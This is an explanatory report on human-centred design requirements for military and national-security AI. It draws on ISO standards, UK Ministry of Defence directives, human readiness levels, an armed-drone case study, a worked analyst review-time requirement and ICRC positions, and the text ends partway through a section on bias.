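# Human-centred design requirements for military and national security AI

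## What human-centred design means for a military AI system

Human-centred design means developing a system from people's needs and limits, involving people in design and testing, and repeating this work until the result meets those needs. Governments now ask for it in military AI. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 63 states endorsed a Blueprint for Action under which military uses of AI should be ethical and human-centric. Military uses of AI go well beyond weapons. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of a global commission on military AI that the Dutch foreign ministry launched, covers uses from recruitment and document handling to coordinating weapons in battle.

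The idea of human-centred design is older than AI. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (Xu, 2026) places the turning point at the Second World War. Before the war, engineers took the machine's design as given and relied on the operator's skill and training to make it work. Afterwards they began to shape the controls and displays to fit the operator. In the 1980s, personal computers were again hard for many people to use because their makers had built them mainly for experts, and human-centred design took its present name and form in response.

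### The method

The current reference text is ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), an international standard usually cited as ISO 9241-210, which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2025. It describes four activities. If a defence ministry wants software that helps analysts search drone video, the developers first study the context of use, which covers the users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their surroundings. Here that includes who watches the video, at what point in a shift, and who is waiting for the answer. Next, the developers specify what users require, for instance that an analyst can go from any alert back to the frames that triggered it. Then they produce a design, which may at first be only a sketch or a mock-up. Finally, they evaluate it with users against the requirements. If analysts misread the alerts, the developers return to an earlier activity,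 perhaps to redesign the screen or to correct their understanding of the analysts' job.

Iteration is central to human-centred design because, according to ISO, nobody can specify every detail of how people will interact with a system at the outset, and many needs surface only when users react to something concrete. Iteration also distinguishes human-centred design from a usability test at the end of a project. A late test may well reveal that analysts misread the alerts, but by then the developers have settled how the work is divided between person and software, and the practical remedies are a warning notice or another day of training. The ISO standard includes a test with users at final acceptance, as one in a series that begins with early mock-ups and continues with feedback from operational use.

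ISO chose the word "human-centred" over "user-centred" because a system also affects people who do not use it. The standard already defines "user" broadly to include people who operate the system, rely on its output, maintain it, or train others on it. Developers should also identify every other group that the system can affect, directly or indirectly, and take those people into account. However, the principle of involvement throughout design and development names only users.

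ISO measures usability by how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily specified users reach specified goals. A targeting tool can therefore score well if officers use it to approve strikes accurately, quickly and without strain, even if the strikes are wrong. The standard also does not cover health or safety in detail. A contractor who followed it fully would have shown that the intended users can work with the product, but not that the product is safe to use in a war.

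AI also makes human-centred design harder to apply. Xu explains that conventional software follows fixed rules and gives predictable output, whereas an AI system's output is probabilistic and its behaviour may change as it learns. Machine-learning systems may also perform poorly on inputs unlike their training data, a weakness that GC REAIM calls brittleness. An evaluation with users therefore covers only the version of the system and the conditions that were tested. Developers have to repeat it after an update or a move to different terrain.

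### Three kinds of system

A decision-support system gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions, while a person formally decides. For example, software might use video, intercepted radio traffic and patrol reports to give a targeting officer a list of possible targets, with the most promising at the top. The officer chooses the target, but the ranking influences the choice, because an officer with ten minutes will look at the top of the list and may never reach the bottom.

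An intelligence or surveillance tool may instead flag people, for example by comparing faces at a checkpoint with a watch-list and alerting an analyst to a match. Analysts want such help because they have more material than they can read. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British defence ministry's science laboratory, describes information arriving in such volume, variety and speed that analysts struggle to judge its truth. It also separates puzzles, which have a checkable answer, from mysteries, which depend on human behaviour and may have no answer. Whether a face matches a photograph is a puzzle, but whether a person is about to become dangerous is closer to a mystery. A tool that flags people on the second basis is much harder to evaluate, because a wrong flag may never be discovered.

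An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Some ships carry a close-in defence that, once the crew switches it on, detects an approaching missile and fires. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, a white paper for the European Defence Agency (Monogioudis, Costa Giraldo et al., 2025), names ship defences and Israel's Iron Dome as exceptions in current operations, where people still make most decisions. As far as the public knows, the most advanced commercial AI models belong with the first two kinds of system. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that the US military is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, and that the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic has called such models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

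### In, on and out of the loop

Three common phrases describe a person's position relative to the "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) relates them to the US directive on autonomy in weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. This includes "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody steers after launch, because a person chose the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, which US policy does not prohibit, the weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

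A case study annexed to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) shows how quickly a system can move between these positions. A drone operator several kilometres behind the front is trying to stop enemy armoured vehicles. Jamming keeps cutting the radio link, and a colleague has just lost a drone on its final approach. She switches on the autonomous mode, confirms the vehicle she is tracking, and flies the drone towards it. Several hundred metres from the vehicle, she loses the video feed. The drone continues on its own, and a teammate watching through another aircraft reports that the vehicle has stopped.

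The working group behind the case study calls this full autonomy, and nobody could have called off the attack once the link was lost. Under the American definition, the drone looks more like a fire-and-forget weapon, because the operator picked the target. The case study raises but does not answer the question of whether the drone would have looked for the same target or another if it had lost the vehicle in the dust. If the drone would have found a new target, it was an autonomous weapon all along, and the operator needed to know that before she pressed the button. The working group's remedy is a "human-before-the-loop", meaning that commanders settle the rules of engagement and the drone's response to a lost link in advance. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and disputes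 over such cases are one reason why.

The phrases are less useful for the other two kinds of system. A tool that ranks targets only recommends, so a person is always in the loop, whether the officer studies each recommendation for an hour or approves it in seconds. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover such tools.

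### The lifecycle

The loop describes the moment of use. Many of the choices that determine what an operator can do then are made earlier, and some are made later. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, therefore look for human involvement at every stage from conception to retirement. GC REAIM divides this lifecycle into nine stages, taken from the IEEE Standards Association.

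| Stage | What people do |
|---|---|
| Before development | Define the purpose and limits of the system and the case for building it |
| Research and development | Collect data, design, build, test and carry out legal review |
| Procurement and acquisition | Check that the product meets operational needs |
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Check in repeated rounds that it works as intended |
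| Education, training and human-system integration | Prepare decision-makers, commanders and users |
| Political and strategic considerations | Make sure leaders understand how the system can fail |
| Operational command and control | Decide when to use it, oversee it, maintain and update it |
| Tactical employment | Use and monitor it in the field |
| Review, reuse or retirement | Keep it, modify it or withdraw it |

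The fifth row is headed "Considering the human" in the original. A programme manager who read the rows as a checklist could easily conclude that this starts after the system is bought, a habit that human-centred design is meant to break. GC REAIM does not intend this. It notes that stages overlap and change order, and its guiding principles call for design and testing that safeguard human agency across the whole lifecycle.

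### Why defence is a hard case

Human-centred design relies on consulting people, and ISO holds that involving users becomes more effective the more they and the developers interact. Much of defence keeps the two groups apart. Many systems and procedures are secret, so a developer may not know how a unit really works, and a user without the right clearance may not learn how the software does. The barrier is higher for people outside the armed forces, because an opponent could use a full account of what a surveillance tool looks for to avoid it. Monogioudis and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy often conflicts with transparency and call for protocols to balance the two, but they do not specify what those protocols would contain. European civil law does not settle the matter, because the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

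The designer of a military system has to expect an adversary to study it and try to defeat it by jamming its signals, disguising vehicles or corrupting the data from which it learns. The adversary therefore controls part of the context of use, on which the whole method of human-centred design rests. The designer of a banking website, by contrast, can assume that next year's customers will behave much like this year's. US policy on weapons testing, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, requires weapons to function "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This requirement is sound but difficult to meet, because the testers have to guess the countermeasures.

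Time is short both in use and in design. The drone operator had to choose her mode while the vehicles closed in, and her next drone was ready before she could think about the last one. Evaluators have longer, but they are also short of time. Dstl reports that few military personnel are available for controlled trials and that permission takes a long time to obtain. Even a completed trial may be inconclusive, because intelligence analysts rarely learn what would have happened if they had decided differently. Dstl found experiments less useful than it had hoped, and it accepts rougher, faster methods for equipment that forces need at once.

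The hardest problem is how to account for people who are affected by a system but do not use it. A civilian near the target, or a traveller whom software wrongly flags, never chose to be involved and may not know that the system exists. Others are harmed because the system works as intended, such as the crew of the armoured vehicle, who were the drone's target. Consumer products have no equivalent, and defence bodies have not agreed on how to classify such people. The European Defence Agency case study lists civilians around the target, the environment and future generations as stakeholders, but not the enemy crew. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) includes targets of military action among the people whom a project must identify and consider. Friendly troops should also be included. The drone in the case study could not tell friend from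 foe because both sides used similar equipment, and its operator knew this when she flew it over her own lines.

### Whose needs come first

"Human-centred" can therefore mean at least three things, each with different requirements for the drone. A design centred on the operator needs a display that makes the current mode unmistakable and an honest estimate of whether the drone can hit a moving vehicle through dust. A design centred on the affected person starts with who else is near that vehicle, and may lead to a rule against using the autonomous mode there. A design centred on the person who answers for the outcome requires that someone identifiable understood and decided what the drone would do after the link failed, which is the concern behind the phrase "meaningful human control". Some reject the programme because of the burdens it imposes, above all delay, when defence ministries now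 want speed. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the deadlines came exactly two months after the US defence secretary proposed the command. Others think the requirements achieve too little, because a ministry could meet them all and still field a system that it should never have built.

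## The case for designing around the people who use the system

Human factors is the study of what people can see, remember, decide and physically do, and of how to fit equipment to those abilities. Its practitioners put the operator first because they believe a system that its operators cannot use well is unsafe and performs badly in combat. In the foreword to the British Ministry of Defence's guidance, *Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (JSP 912, 2024), the ministry's director of engineering and safety writes that people have to operate equipment in "fatigue, hunger, stress and even fear", and that its usability in such conditions will determine operational success. "If your human readiness lags technology readiness, you are going to fail," Sylvain Bruni of the company Aptima said at an aerospace conference in January 2026, as Censer reported.

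The standard cautionary example is the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. According to See (2020), in *Maturation of the Human Readiness Level Scale*, the US Army fielded it as a fully mature technology. Its designers had worked to a specified probability of destroying the target, assuming that the person firing would make no mistakes. But firing took 18 separate steps, and the probability of a kill was 30% lower when soldiers operated the missile. See relies on a 1986 newspaper report, so the exact figure may be unreliable, but the shortfall arose because the designers had not allowed for human error.

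Software can also fail because its users abandon it. Ratanaphruks (2026), in *User-in-the-Loop or User-Out-of-the-Loop*, describes how DCGS-A, a US Army intelligence system, frustrated analysts so much that they preferred commercial tools. The Army later turned to a vendor that worked more closely with users, and most of the problems went away. Ratanaphruks used public sources to score ten American defence software programmes, and those that gave users a larger role in purchase and development tended to have better reported results. This is an association in a small sample, and newer programmes have had less time to receive bad reports. Ratanaphruks also inferred attention to users partly from the type of contract, so the scores cannot separate the benefit of human-factors work from that of a more flexible contract.

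### The duties in JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. Paragraphs 115 to 131 turn the human-factors position into duties for projects of every type, from combat systems to office software. The directive uses "must" for compulsory duties and "should" for recommended practice. A project must apply a recognised human-centred design method throughout the lifecycle, including entry into service and later updates. The team must identify the users and understand their characteristics. It must also write human-factors requirements, each with criteria for accepting or rejecting the result, and involve users in development and testing.

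The directive also requires users to help test software updates and any AI that the developers have trained or retrained, so their involvement continues after delivery. This is one of its most useful clauses because a retrained model may fail on different cases, leaving analysts who have learned the old model's weak spots watching for the wrong mistakes.

Other duties are recommended rather than compulsory. A project "should" give the design work adequate resources, draw on established human-factors principles, and build interfaces that let users understand the system's behaviour. The cover note also describes the whole directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", and tells organisations that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. A British system in service today may therefore not meet even the compulsory clauses.

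A footnote defines "users" broadly, to include operators, maintainers and support staff, but also people who come into contact with the system or are "affected by the system". Taken literally, this would oblige the developers of a face-matching tool for checkpoints to involve travellers in its design and testing, which is more than the ISO standard requires. The directive does not explain how a project would find such people or what it could safely tell them. The training clauses are clearly written for people who operate the system. JSP 912, which the directive makes compulsory for military capability, requires a detailed description of the "target audience", meaning the people who will operate, support, sustain and maintain the equipment. A team building the checkpoint tool could therefore comply fully with JSP 912 without describing the travellers.

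### Dividing the work and training for it

The directive's most demanding requirements concern function allocation, the division of work between people and AI. A project must analyse this division in every mode of operation and at every level of autonomy. The analysis must show that people remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. It must also establish what people contribute to safety, performance, resilience and the prevention of bias, and provide evidence for legal reviews and safety cases. For example, a team building a drone that can finish an attack after losing its radio link would need to describe what the operator and the AI each do in manual flight, in assisted tracking and after the link has failed. The team would also need to describe what the operator must know at each change of mode.

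An efficient division of work can leave the remaining person with too much to watch. Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022), in *Case Study*, describe an allied exercise in 2018 in which one operator managed 17 uncrewed vehicles with experimental control software. Each vehicle usually needs a team of about four, so the operator was potentially doing the work of 68 people. The exercise is good evidence that the software could coordinate the vehicles, but weaker evidence of how much one person would notice if several went wrong together. Gaetjens and colleagues advise developers that the fastest or most accurate algorithm does not necessarily help a decision-maker most, and that a less efficient one may sometimes be more appropriate.

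The same control software takes the operator through nine required steps, based on the law of armed conflict, before a weapon can be released. Unlike the Stinger's eighteen steps, which were a defect, these serve a purpose, and removing them to save time would be a mistake. More automation also need not mean less human control. In *Human-Centred AI in Military Cyber Operations*, Maathuis adopts the view that designers should aim for high levels of both. In one example, software helps judge whether the unintended damage from malware would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. From the design phase onwards, the designers decide how much autonomy the software has and how people interact with it.

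Under JSP 936, training should help users calibrate their trust, which means relying on the system only as much as its performance in the current conditions justifies. An analyst might rightly rely on a vehicle detector in clear weather and doubt it in fog. The people who decide whether to use the system need this training as much as its operators do. The training has to include unusual cases that strain the team and make it revert to older methods, because a team that has practised only with a working system will be slow when the system fails. Where people and AI adapt to each other during training, the project must assure the behaviour of each team separately, which could become expensive for a force with hundreds of teams.

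### Turning a need into a contract requirement

JSP 912 sets out an administrative process that runs from defining what users need, through tenders, design and acceptance tests, to feedback from the system in service. A project produces a human-factors plan, an early analysis of the risks that people will face or cause, and a register that tracks those risks. Bidders must submit their own plan and state how they will comply with each requirement.

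The most useful part explains what a requirement must contain. Each human-factors requirement for a system needs an owner, a "threshold" that it must reach, an "objective" that it should preferably reach, a priority that includes whether managers may trade it away, and a proposed way to prove compliance. "The display shall be easy to understand" lacks nearly all of these. The ministry publishes generic requirements to start from, but warns that they will not be specific or measurable until somebody adapts them to the system. That person may not be an expert, because early in a project the responsible officer is unlikely to work on human factors full-time and the role requires only "awareness" as a minimum level of knowledge.

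JSP 936 says in another footnote that JSP 912 and its supporting standard do not specifically address AI. A project team therefore has a sound procedure for writing requirements, but no specific guidance on a component that may behave differently after retraining, or on how to measure whether operators notice wrong output. The ministry's AI Practitioner's Handbook adds advice for suppliers. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, this includes involving business, technical and user groups in testing.

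### Human readiness levels

Managers often track new equipment by technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that NASA created in the 1970s. A high level indicates that the technology works, but not that people can use it. The human readiness scale, which became an American national standard in 2021, measures how ready the technology is for people to use. Steelman and Handley describe its nine levels, grouped into three phases, in *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)*.

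| Phase | Level | What the project has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 1 | The team has studied the relevant human abilities, limits and behaviour |
| | 2 | It has defined human-centred concepts and design guidelines |
| | 3 | It has set requirements for human performance and for interaction with the technology |
| Demonstration | 4 | It has modelled the design, compared alternatives and tested parts of the task |
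| | 5 | It has evaluated prototypes in simulations of parts of the mission |
| | 6 | The mature design works in a realistic simulation or the real environment |
| Full-scale testing and use | 7 | Representative users have tested the design in the operational environment |
| | 8 | They have tested the completed system in mission operations, and it has approval |
| | 9 | Forces use it successfully across its full range of operations and keep monitoring how people perform with it |

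To move up a level, a project team must answer set questions and produce the evidence required by the exit criteria. Managers can use the scale to see early on when human readiness lags behind the technology. For example, a targeting tool at technology level 7 and human level 3 has software that runs in the field but only a list of requirements for the people who will use it.

The US defence department adopted the scale in August 2025. *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025) advises advancing the two scales together, since late changes for users cost more and cause more disruption. The Army was already using the scale. Pamela Savage-Knepshield, who leads this work on the Army's artillery software, wants soldiers to concentrate on their job rather than on remembering what the buttons mean. That software also did well in Ratanaphruks's scoring, although it came from traditional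 contractors. Judi See, who led the writing of the standard, told the January 2026 conference that the Pentagon now treats human and technical readiness as equals, and that contractors will follow because the scale will appear in their contracts. The official announcement, however, says only that programmes "can" apply the scale within their existing processes, and does not oblige them to.

Handley, in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)*, points out that the HRL standard defines the levels but no process for generating the evidence for each one, and that many organisations have no formal process either. Two contractors could both claim level 6 after very different amounts of testing.

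An AI model can also be technically accurate and still unsuitable for the people who rely on it. Yalim and Handley (2025), in *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, propose that a project should pass a technical and a social test at every readiness level. Their example is a model that ranks maintenance jobs. At level 1, the team identifies the records the model will learn from and studies how engineers and managers interpret them. At level 4, the model has to meet its performance targets, and maintenance staff try an early prototype on part of the task. Yalim and Handley recognise that systems that keep learning are a problem for the scheme. A tool that has reached level 8 may have to be assessed again after retraining.

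### What the armed drone adds

The human-factors annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) follows an operator whose drone completes its attack after the video link fails. It traces good and bad effects on the task, the operator, her team, the armed forces and the regulators. Several of the benefits reverse when the link fails. While the link works, live video and a view of the drone's path help the operator anticipate what the drone will do, and her workload falls. Once it fails, she cannot tell whether the drone is still heading for its target, or whether jamming, distance or a fault has cut her off. Her workload rises, and she turns to teammates for information, which distracts them from their own tasks. A trial on a range with a good signal would record only the benefits. This is a strong argument for the British rule that function allocation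 must cover every mode.

The working group suggests that forces could instruct the system to attack only infrastructure, and never when it detects human life. This benefit fits poorly with the case study, in which the operator is attacking armoured personnel carriers and the software on board cannot tell friend from foe. A project that copied the benefit into its safety case would be claiming an ability that the drone in the case study does not have.

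The case study gives a project team a list of requirements. Operators need a clear display of the mode, an estimate of the drone's chances, recovery rules settled in advance, and a way to know when they can take back control. The display must not overload them, and they need fresh training as the software changes. The armed forces must also plan for what happens to the operator after a disaster. If the drone had hit friendly troops, she might have felt guilty for life even though she could not have stopped it. The working group calls such a person the "second victim" and wants the organisation to share responsibility with her. The term implies a first victim, who gets far less attention. The scenario is an illustration rather than a trial, so it can help a team find requirements but cannot show that meeting them would have prevented an accident.

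Salmon, King and colleagues (2024), in *A framework of human factors methods for safe, ethical, and usable artificial intelligence*, offer a more systematic way to plan the work. They used a review of existing human-factors methods and a series of workshops to draw up activities for the whole defence lifecycle, with methods for each phase. A project that followed the framework would produce a plan for what to assess, when and how, with ethical principles assessed alongside safety and usability. Salmon and colleagues stress the need to start early, but they also call for new methods for the earliest stage, when a ministry is still deciding what capability it needs. Teams therefore have the fewest tools at that stage, even though it is when they are most free to change course. The paper leaves applications of the framework to future research.

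### A worked requirement for review time

An example with invented figures shows what these documents require in practice. Four analysts on an eight-hour shift, with 1,920 minutes between them, check nominations, which are people or places that software proposes as possible targets. If the software produces 200 nominations, the analysts have 9.6 minutes for each, but if it produces 2,000, they have about 58 seconds. The screen may look the same in both cases, and a person still approves every nomination. But the larger workload risks what Boardman and McNeish call "nominal" control, in which people are present but lack the time, understanding or ability to influence the result.

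Boardman and McNeish reproduce a model requirement from a NATO research group. The system must give a trained person "sufficient time" to understand the situation and the system's state, predict what the system will do, make a decision and carry it out. The group deliberately left each project to specify and test the amount of time.

To do so, the team could watch trained analysts work through realistic cases without a deadline. Suppose the analysts need an average of six minutes to study the video, look for civilians and consult a second source, and that breaks and handovers take up a fifth of the shift. Four analysts would then have 1,536 minutes between them, enough to check 256 nominations. They could check 200 and have time left for hard cases, but 2,000 would need 32 analysts. The team can now write a requirement in the form that JSP 912 prescribes, again with invented figures.

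| Measure | Threshold | Objective | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | The software releases nominations no faster than one per six minutes of available analyst time | One per seven minutes | Logs from full eight-hour trials |
| Workload | Average rating no higher than 60 out of 100 in the final hour | 50 | Questionnaire during each trial |
| Error detection | Analysts reject at least 90% of planted errors and no more than 10% of sound nominations | 95% and 5% | Trials in which analysts do not know which nominations are false |

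The head of the analysis cell might be responsible for this requirement, with authority to trade away the objectives but not the thresholds. Each measure covers a weakness in the others. Time alone is weak evidence, because an analyst can leave a file open for six minutes without reading it. A low workload may mean that the tool is helpful or that the analysts have stopped checking. Error detection needs two limits, because an analyst who rejected everything would catch every error. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Proposed Standard* would similarly require testers to examine whether people detect inaccurate AI output and react appropriately, and whether AI changes human performance in unintended ways.

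The trial also has to be large enough to give a reliable catch rate. If analysts catch 18 of 20 planted errors, they score 90%, but their true rate could plausibly be between 68% and 99%. If they catch 180 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 85% to 94%. At 20 planted errors per shift, the larger trial takes ten shifts and 40 analyst-days. Dstl has complained that few military personnel are available for trials, so projects may often settle for the smaller one. Under JSP 936, users also have to be involved in testing again whenever the developers retrain the model.

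To meet the requirement, the force must also decide how to handle the 2,000 nominations. It can find 28 more analysts or cap nominations at 256. It can also let software discard the other 87% unseen, which would satisfy the limit on review time but leave the software to determine which possible threats nobody examines. Letting software approve the easy cases would delegate even more. Any of these options might be defensible for some system, but the force should record its choice in the function-allocation analysis before the first shift starts.

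### Faster approval of wrong outputs

The main weakness of this position is that good usability can speed up the acceptance of wrong outputs. Suppose a redesign puts all the evidence on one screen, and trials show that analysts need two minutes for each nomination instead of six. The team revises its time limit, and four analysts can handle 768 nominations a shift, three times as many as before. They also report less strain and greater satisfaction. But if a tenth of the nominations are wrong and the analysts still catch 90% of the errors, wrong approvals rise from about three per shift to about eight. If the smoother screen also encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and detection falls to 70%, wrong approvals rise to about 23.

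Human-factors specialists can fairly reply that they ask for calibrated trust, not as much trust as possible, and that a team that kept the error-detection threshold would reject the redesign at 70%. But the team would not reject it at 90%, because the threshold limits the proportion of errors that get through, not their number. Adding a limit on wrong approvals per shift would fix this.

The reply also depends on testers knowing which outputs are wrong. They can plant a misidentified vehicle or false coordinates, but they cannot plant a wrong prediction that someone will become dangerous, because nobody can establish the right answer. The test also doesn't assess the rules for nominating people. If those rules are too loose, an analyst can pass the test by correctly confirming that a man meets them, even if he should not be on the list.

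## The case for giving priority to the people a system can harm

Humanitarian bodies, human rights groups and some academics want designers to start with the people a system can harm, because these people have more at stake than its users. If an analyst wrongly confirms a man as a target, the error may kill him. An analyst who struggles with the software can complain, ask for training or go back to the old tool, but the man never sees it and can do none of this.

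The best-known version of this view comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect and assist people in armed conflict. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) describes at least two dimensions of a human-centred approach, a focus on the people AI may affect and the legal responsibility of those who use it or order its use. The submission lists affected people first but does not explicitly rank the two. Affected people include enemy soldiers, because the ICRC judges weapons by their actual or foreseeable effects on combatants as well as civilians.

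An annex applies this approach to decision-support systems in 16 recommendations, several of which would change a design brief. Armed forces should ask whether to use such a tool at all before they ask how. Developers should test the tool in simulations that include civilians who move and react to events, and an enemy who tries to deceive the tool. They should also consider tools built to protect people, such as software that recognises protective emblems or warns troops that civilians are nearby. Where AI supports detention, the authorities should stay in direct contact with detainees, partly to notice problems early.

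The ICRC distrusts promises that new weapons will spare civilians. In *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield without oversight*, a statement to the UN Security Council, ICRC chief legal officer Droege recalled that promoters once advertised chemical weapons as more benign than artillery and blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets. She added that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought widespread devastation, not better outcomes for civilians. This history is a good reason to demand evidence, but it cannot show how many civilians would have died in those wars without the technology. The ICRC accepts that careful use of decision-support systems may reduce harm to civilians.

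Human rights groups extend the argument to people whom nobody is trying to attack. Privacy International prepared its *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) for a three-day UN exchange on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, which Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026) describe in *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism*. In the statement, the charity maintains that human rights law applies throughout the lifecycle of AI, in peace and in war. On this view, a person whose photograph helps to train a face-matching tool has a claim on its developers before any soldier uses it.

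### The British human-centricity principle

JSP 936 sets out a procedure that reflects part of this position. Under its principle of "human-centricity", a project team must identify everyone who interacts with the system or is affected by its development or use, including the targets of military action. The team must then assess the effects on each group, make them as positive as possible, and justify any negative effects by showing that the benefits outweigh them. If the system has several modes or levels of autonomy, the team must repeat the assessment for each.

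The UK Ministry of Defence also lists factors that the assessment should consider. They come from its policy on human security, which concerns the safety and welfare of people and communities as well as states. The right-hand column below applies the factors to an invented example, a face-matching tool at a military checkpoint.

| Factor | Aim in the directive | Question for the checkpoint tool |
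|---|---|---|
| Personal or physical | Minimise unnecessary physical harm | What might guards do to someone after a wrong match? |
| Political | Uphold democratic values and free expression | Will people stop going to meetings on the far side? |
| Economic | Maintain or improve quality of life | Who loses a day's pay when the queue grows? |
| Cultural or community | Maintain relationships with cultural heritage | Does the tool work for people who cover their heads? |
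| Health | Prevent illness | Can a patient reach the clinic after a false alarm? |
| Food | Maintain access to an adequate diet | Can farmers get fresh produce to market? |
| Environmental or climate | Limit environmental damage and keep access to resources fair | How much energy does the system use? |
| Informational | Give people appropriate information without manipulating them | Do travellers know that software is scanning them? |

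The directive introduces these as "seven factors" but lists eight. *What does Human Centricity mean in the context of AI development*, a training card made with Dstl, covers only the first seven. It omits the eighth, access to information, which matters a great deal to people under surveillance. If they do not know about the system, they cannot use the redress that the directive also requires.

The card describes the principle as, in effect, a cost-benefit analysis that covers adversaries as well as civilians and the ministry's own staff. But such an analysis takes affected people into account without giving them priority. If the checkpoint tool saves thousands of soldiers a little time and sends three innocent travellers to prison, a team could add up the effects and approve it. Someone who gave priority to the travellers would want a limit on wrongful detentions that held however much time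 the tool saved. The directive requires a halt where ethical risks are unacceptable, for instance because severe harm is already occurring, but it does not set such limits in advance.

The assessment also helps determine who must approve the project. Projects with the most serious ethical risks go to the ministry's second permanent secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. But the rating depends on "residual" risk, meaning the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and work as intended. A team that expects guards to catch every wrong match can therefore give its tool a low rating and have it approved at a lower level, even if tired guards rarely overrule the screen.

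The ministry and the ICRC also start from different presumptions. According to the directive's cover note, compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does. The ministry accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver ethically, but thinks it much more likely that a concept could succeed if the project follows the process. So a British team will tend to look for a better version of the checkpoint tool, while a team following the ICRC would first have to show that the checkpoint needs such a tool.

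### From a list of people to a design

Stakeholder mapping, or listing everyone with an interest in a system, is easy to do badly. For the checkpoint tool, a team might list only "guards" and "travellers". A more careful map would divide the travellers by what could go wrong for them. A woman who resembles someone on the watch-list could face a search every morning. A man listed by mistake is in danger even if the software matches his face perfectly. The map should also include people who never reach the gate, such as a child waiting for a parent the guards have detained.

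The range of people a system can harm also grows over time. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) warns that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons designed to attack people, and that these weapons could spread beyond armed conflict. A checkpoint tool that a force sells or leaves behind carries the same risks. Nobody can identify every future victim, but a design team can ask what a hostile owner could do with the tool's watch-list and make sure operators can erase the list quickly.

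The impact assessment then examines how each mode could affect each group. If the tool only alerts a guard, a wrong match may delay the traveller a few minutes while the guard checks her papers. If the tool closes the gate automatically, the same error may trap a crowd under enemy shelling. The team might respond by removing the automatic mode or letting guards open the gate by hand. It would then repeat the assessment, because an override may create new risks for the guards.

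Value-sensitive design offers a way to make such choices deliberately. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed it for computer systems in the early 1990s, and Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023) explains how it could apply to autonomous weapons. It combines three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, designers decide which values matter, whose values to include and how to handle conflicts between them. They distinguish direct stakeholders, who interact with the technology, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by its use but often ignored by designers. In the empirical investigation, they use interviews, observation and other social research to learn what these people value and which trade-offs they would accept. In the technical investigation, they examine how a design supports or hinders those values and change it accordingly. Designers can return to any of the three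 investigations in light of what they learn from the others.

Firearm safeties show why it matters whose values designers include. Some rifles have a separate lever that the user must move before firing. Some pistols instead have a safety built into the trigger, which prevents accidental shots without the delay of moving a lever. Boshuijzen-van Burken observes that the trigger safety protects users and bystanders but may make the target less safe, because it removes a moment in which the user might have reconsidered. Either design could satisfy a requirement that the weapon be "safe", so that requirement would not settle the choice.

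In software, such choices are often hidden in numerical settings. The checkpoint tool reports a match when the similarity between two faces exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more wanted people but also stops more innocent ones. An engineer may set it to maximise overall accuracy without noticing that they are also deciding how many travellers to stop for each wanted person caught.

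Value-sensitive design does not by itself give priority to the vulnerable. Boshuijzen-van Burken reports a common criticism that the method lacks ethical commitments, so a majority of stakeholders could approve a design that badly harms a minority. She also notes that one proposal for autonomous weapons would mainly include the values of military stakeholders. A team could therefore follow every step and still leave out the people a drone could harm. Giving them priority is a separate moral decision that someone has to make before the stakeholder interviews begin.

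### How skewed data falls on particular groups

Governments have become increasingly concerned about bias in military AI. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in August 2025, defines bias as an unintended, systemic and unfair inclination towards or against certain people. It can begin in society, for example when news pictures show dark-skinned terrorists more often than white ones. Developers can add to it when they label data or choose indicators of hostility. It can also appear during use, as a war changes the population and how people move.

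The harm takes two main forms. In one, the software mistakes civilians for threats. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) gives the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers often use them. Software that has learned to associate armed groups of men with the enemy could also mistake hunters, or men carrying rifles to celebrate a festival, for a fighting unit. The danger is greatest where fighters wear no uniform, because developers then have to rely on assumptions about behaviour.

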